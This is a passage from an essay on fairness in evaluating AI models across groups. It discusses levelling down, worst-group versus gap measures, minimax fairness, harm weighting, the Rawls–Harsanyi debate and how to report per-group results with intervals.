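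At some point, the developer decides that more false alarms would reduce accuracy too much. If detection rates for Black and white patients still differ, the developer can equalise them by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient is better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down.

Equalising groups can make the better-served group worse off even when developers don't intend it. Methods for equalising groups usually look for the most accurate model that meets the equality condition. Changing a low-confidence decision loses little accuracy, and every group has some of these decisions. Raising the worse-served group a little and lowering the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way, which would mean overturning high-confidence decisions.

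Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. In both, the gap between groups narrowed because the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Someone who saw only the gap would count all these results as improvements. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the gap as a warning that a system treats groups differently, but object to using it to decide which model to deploy.

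Raising the lowest score is a different aim from closing the gap between groups. Suppose a developer degrades the uneven assistant until it behaves well in 70% of conversations in every domain. The gap falls from 29 points to zero, but the worst-group score stays at 70%, so the developer neither gains nor loses by that measure. Breaking ties by the second-lowest score would rank the original assistant higher, with 99% against the degraded version's 70%.

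The two aims do coincide under one condition, which *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) sets out. A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other available model is better for every group. If such a model also scores the same in every group, it has the highest possible worst-group score. A model with a higher worst-group score would beat it in every group, so it would not be weakly Pareto optimal. The assistant degraded to 70% doesn't meet the condition, because the uniform assistant with 72% is better in all four domains.

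Some training methods minimise the largest group loss instead of equalising losses across groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) searches the models on the Pareto front, where no group can gain unless another loses, for the one with the smallest maximum group risk. Diana, Gill and colleagues also minimise the largest group loss in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), and report datasets on which this was clearly preferable to equal outcomes. Their algorithms can relax this aim, so a developer can study how much overall accuracy they must give up for a better worst-group result.

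Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group. They tested this on census data, with a classifier that predicts whether people have a high income and gives women far fewer positive decisions than men. Requiring equal rates raised the rate for women but lowered it for men, while a minimum rate raised the rate for women to the men's level and left the men's unchanged. The minimum rate reduced overall accuracy more than requiring equal rates did. The results also come from training data, so they show how the method works more than how well it would do on new cases. More positive decisions help only if somebody acts on them properly. In cancer screening, they mean more false alarms and follow-up appointments, which the health service has to fund.

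Levelling down may occasionally be defensible as a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether its marriage law was valid, as a step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. They doubt that this justification often applies to machine learning.

### Rare groups and minor harms

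The worst group may be small, or its failures may do little harm. The table gives hypothetical figures for three of an assistant's domains. Failures are per 1,000 conversations of all kinds, and harm is relative to that of a failure about horoscopes, which counts as 1.

| Domain | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horoscopes | 2% | 40% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
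| Relationships | 30% | 20% | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Medication | 10% | 8% | 8 | 30 | 240 |

Horoscopes have the highest failure rate, relationships have the most failures, and medication has the most total harm. Anthropic used the number of failures when it chose relationships as its target for training. Relationships would also be the right target here if a medication failure were less than 7.5 times as harmful as a relationship failure, since the 60 relationship failures would then do more harm than the 8 medication failures.

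Harm weights are partly guesses, so an evaluator should publish such break-even points. The same error can do different kinds of harm in different uses. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare a face-recognition system that police use to find suspects with one that checks whether people comply with visa conditions. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest in the first use, while a missed match can lead to deportation in the second.

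Weighting by volume again gives small groups little influence on the result, but an evaluator can weight by harm alone. The expected harm per conversation within a domain is the failure rate times the harm per failure, which gives 0.4 for horoscopes, 0.6 for relationships and 2.4 for medication. Medication would remain the worst domain on this measure even if it made up only 0.1% of traffic. Total harm is the better guide for a developer spending a limited budget, while harm per conversation measures the risk to a person who asks about that subject.

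### What Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about

Political philosophers have long asked whether a small gain for the worst-off can outweigh larger losses for everyone else. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999, revised edition) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. One of his answers is the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

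John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected to the rule behind this argument. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose someone in New York can choose between a tedious job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person following maximin would turn it down, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi argues that following the rule amounts to treating the worst outcome as almost certain. Likewise, the uniform assistant was better on average only when at least 93% of traffic was in the fourth domain.

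Harsanyi also gives an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though the other would benefit far more. He proposes that people should choose between social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational person would then prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much people value what happens to them.

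Rawls answered in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He also said that the standard applies to designing a society, not to small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that scale makes no difference, since a country, like a doctor, must decide whether to spend scarce medical resources on the worst-off patients or on those who would benefit most.

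Rawls later accepted that the maximin rule alone can't justify the difference principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. One alternative, which he called restricted utility, guarantees basic liberties, opportunities and an adequate minimum income, and then maximises the average. Anyone could live with its worst outcome, so there is no grave risk for maximin to guard against. Rawls still preferred the difference principle because, once everyone has the minimum, restricted utility lets the better-off gain at the expense of the worst-off. He also expected endless disagreement about how high the minimum should be.

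The dispute remains open. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces it to different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake by either side. Gustafsson's *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues against Rawls's conclusion, and *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends that conclusion against Gustafsson.

Rawls's difference principle resembles a worst-group score, but it implies less for evaluation than the resemblance suggests. Rawls wrote it for a society's basic institutions and says it does not cover how particular goods are shared among particular people. By "least advantaged" he means the people with the lowest income and prospects, who may not be the people with the lowest score on a benchmark. For example, an assistant could score worst with people who ask about tarot cards, and those people could be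 rich. Evaluators can still take from Rawls a reason to find out who is in the worst-scoring group, and whether a gain for others came at the expense of people who already had little.

Harsanyi's argument does not justify reporting only the average score either. He averages utility over people. An average score is taken over conversations, so it gives heavy users more weight, and it treats every failure as equally bad. An evaluator who followed Harsanyi would need to know how much each kind of failure harms the people it affects, and a severe harm to a small group could then outweigh many trivial ones. He also grants that maximin can be a useful approximation in practice because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's utilities, and evaluators rarely have such comparisons.

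Minimax group fairness is about error rates, so it applies directly to evaluations. It implies that the fairer of two models is the one with the better worst-group result, even if its results are less equal across groups. The evaluator still has to decide which groups to list, and whether a group's low score comes from neglect or from harder questions.

### Which measure suits which decision

The table compares the two assistants from the start of this section, with equal traffic in all four domains.

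| Measure | Uneven assistant | Uniform assistant | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.75% | 72% | Choosing for a known and stable mix of users |
| Minimum | 70% | 72% | Promising a level of performance for any mix of the groups |
| Best-to-worst gap | 29 points | 0 points | Deciding whether to investigate a difference |
| Mean of the worst half | 84.5% | 72% | Choosing when the mix may change, but no single group will dominate |
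| Every group at least 65% | Pass | Pass | Deciding whether a system is good enough to release |
| Every group at least 71% | Fail | Pass | The same, with a stricter standard |
| Every group at least 75% | Fail (one group) | Fail (all four) | The same, with a stricter standard still |

The mean of the worst half is the tail average from the section on choosing groups, with a share of 50%. It gives the fourth domain half of the weight, so a weak domain counts more than it does in the ordinary average, but the result doesn't depend on that domain alone.

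For most decisions about releasing an assistant, I expect a threshold combined with an average to work better than the minimum alone. The developer rejects any system that scores below the threshold in at least one group, then chooses the remaining system with the best average. With a threshold of 65%, this picks the uneven assistant. The procedure resembles restricted utility and shares the weakness that people will disagree about where to set the threshold. It also gives the developer no reason to improve performance for a group that has already passed.

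The threshold should be set independently of the test results. For medication questions, it might be based on the error rate of the advice that people would otherwise get. A developer who sets it after seeing the scores can choose 65% to approve the uneven assistant or 71% to reject it. The evaluator also has to allow for chance by requiring the lower end of each group's interval to be above the threshold. If an assistant's true score were 72%, the test would need roughly 7,700 cases per group before a typical 95% interval was entirely above 71%, so an ordinary test has too few cases to resolve a difference that small.

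### Letting the reader choose

Readers of an evaluation have different decisions to make, so the evaluator should publish the results for every group. Here is an example for the uneven assistant, with 400 test cases in each domain, made-up shares of traffic, and simultaneous 95% intervals.

| Domain | Share of traffic | Cases | Behaves well | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 40% | 400 | 99% | 96.8% to 99.7% |
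| Health | 30% | 400 | 99% | 96.8% to 99.7% |
| Law | 20% | 400 | 99% | 96.8% to 99.7% |
| Relationships | 10% | 400 | 70% | 64.0% to 75.4% |

The average for this traffic is 0.90 × 99 + 0.10 × 70 = 96.1%, while the macro average is 91.75%. A report must state its weights, because readers otherwise can't tell which of these "the average" refers to. The worst group is relationships, at 70% (interval 64.0% to 75.4%). A company whose customers ask about relationships half the time can calculate its own average, 84.5%, if their conversations resemble those in the test.

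The report must also explain how the evaluator defined the groups. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, treat evaluation by group as a matter of choices and trade-offs. Some of those choices can change the worst-group score even if the assistant stays the same. The report should state what each group covers, whether the evaluator chose the groups before seeing the results, which small groups the evaluator merged or dropped, and how many cases belonged to no group. It should also say who or what assigned cases to groups, how often those labels were wrong, and how the conversations entered the sample.
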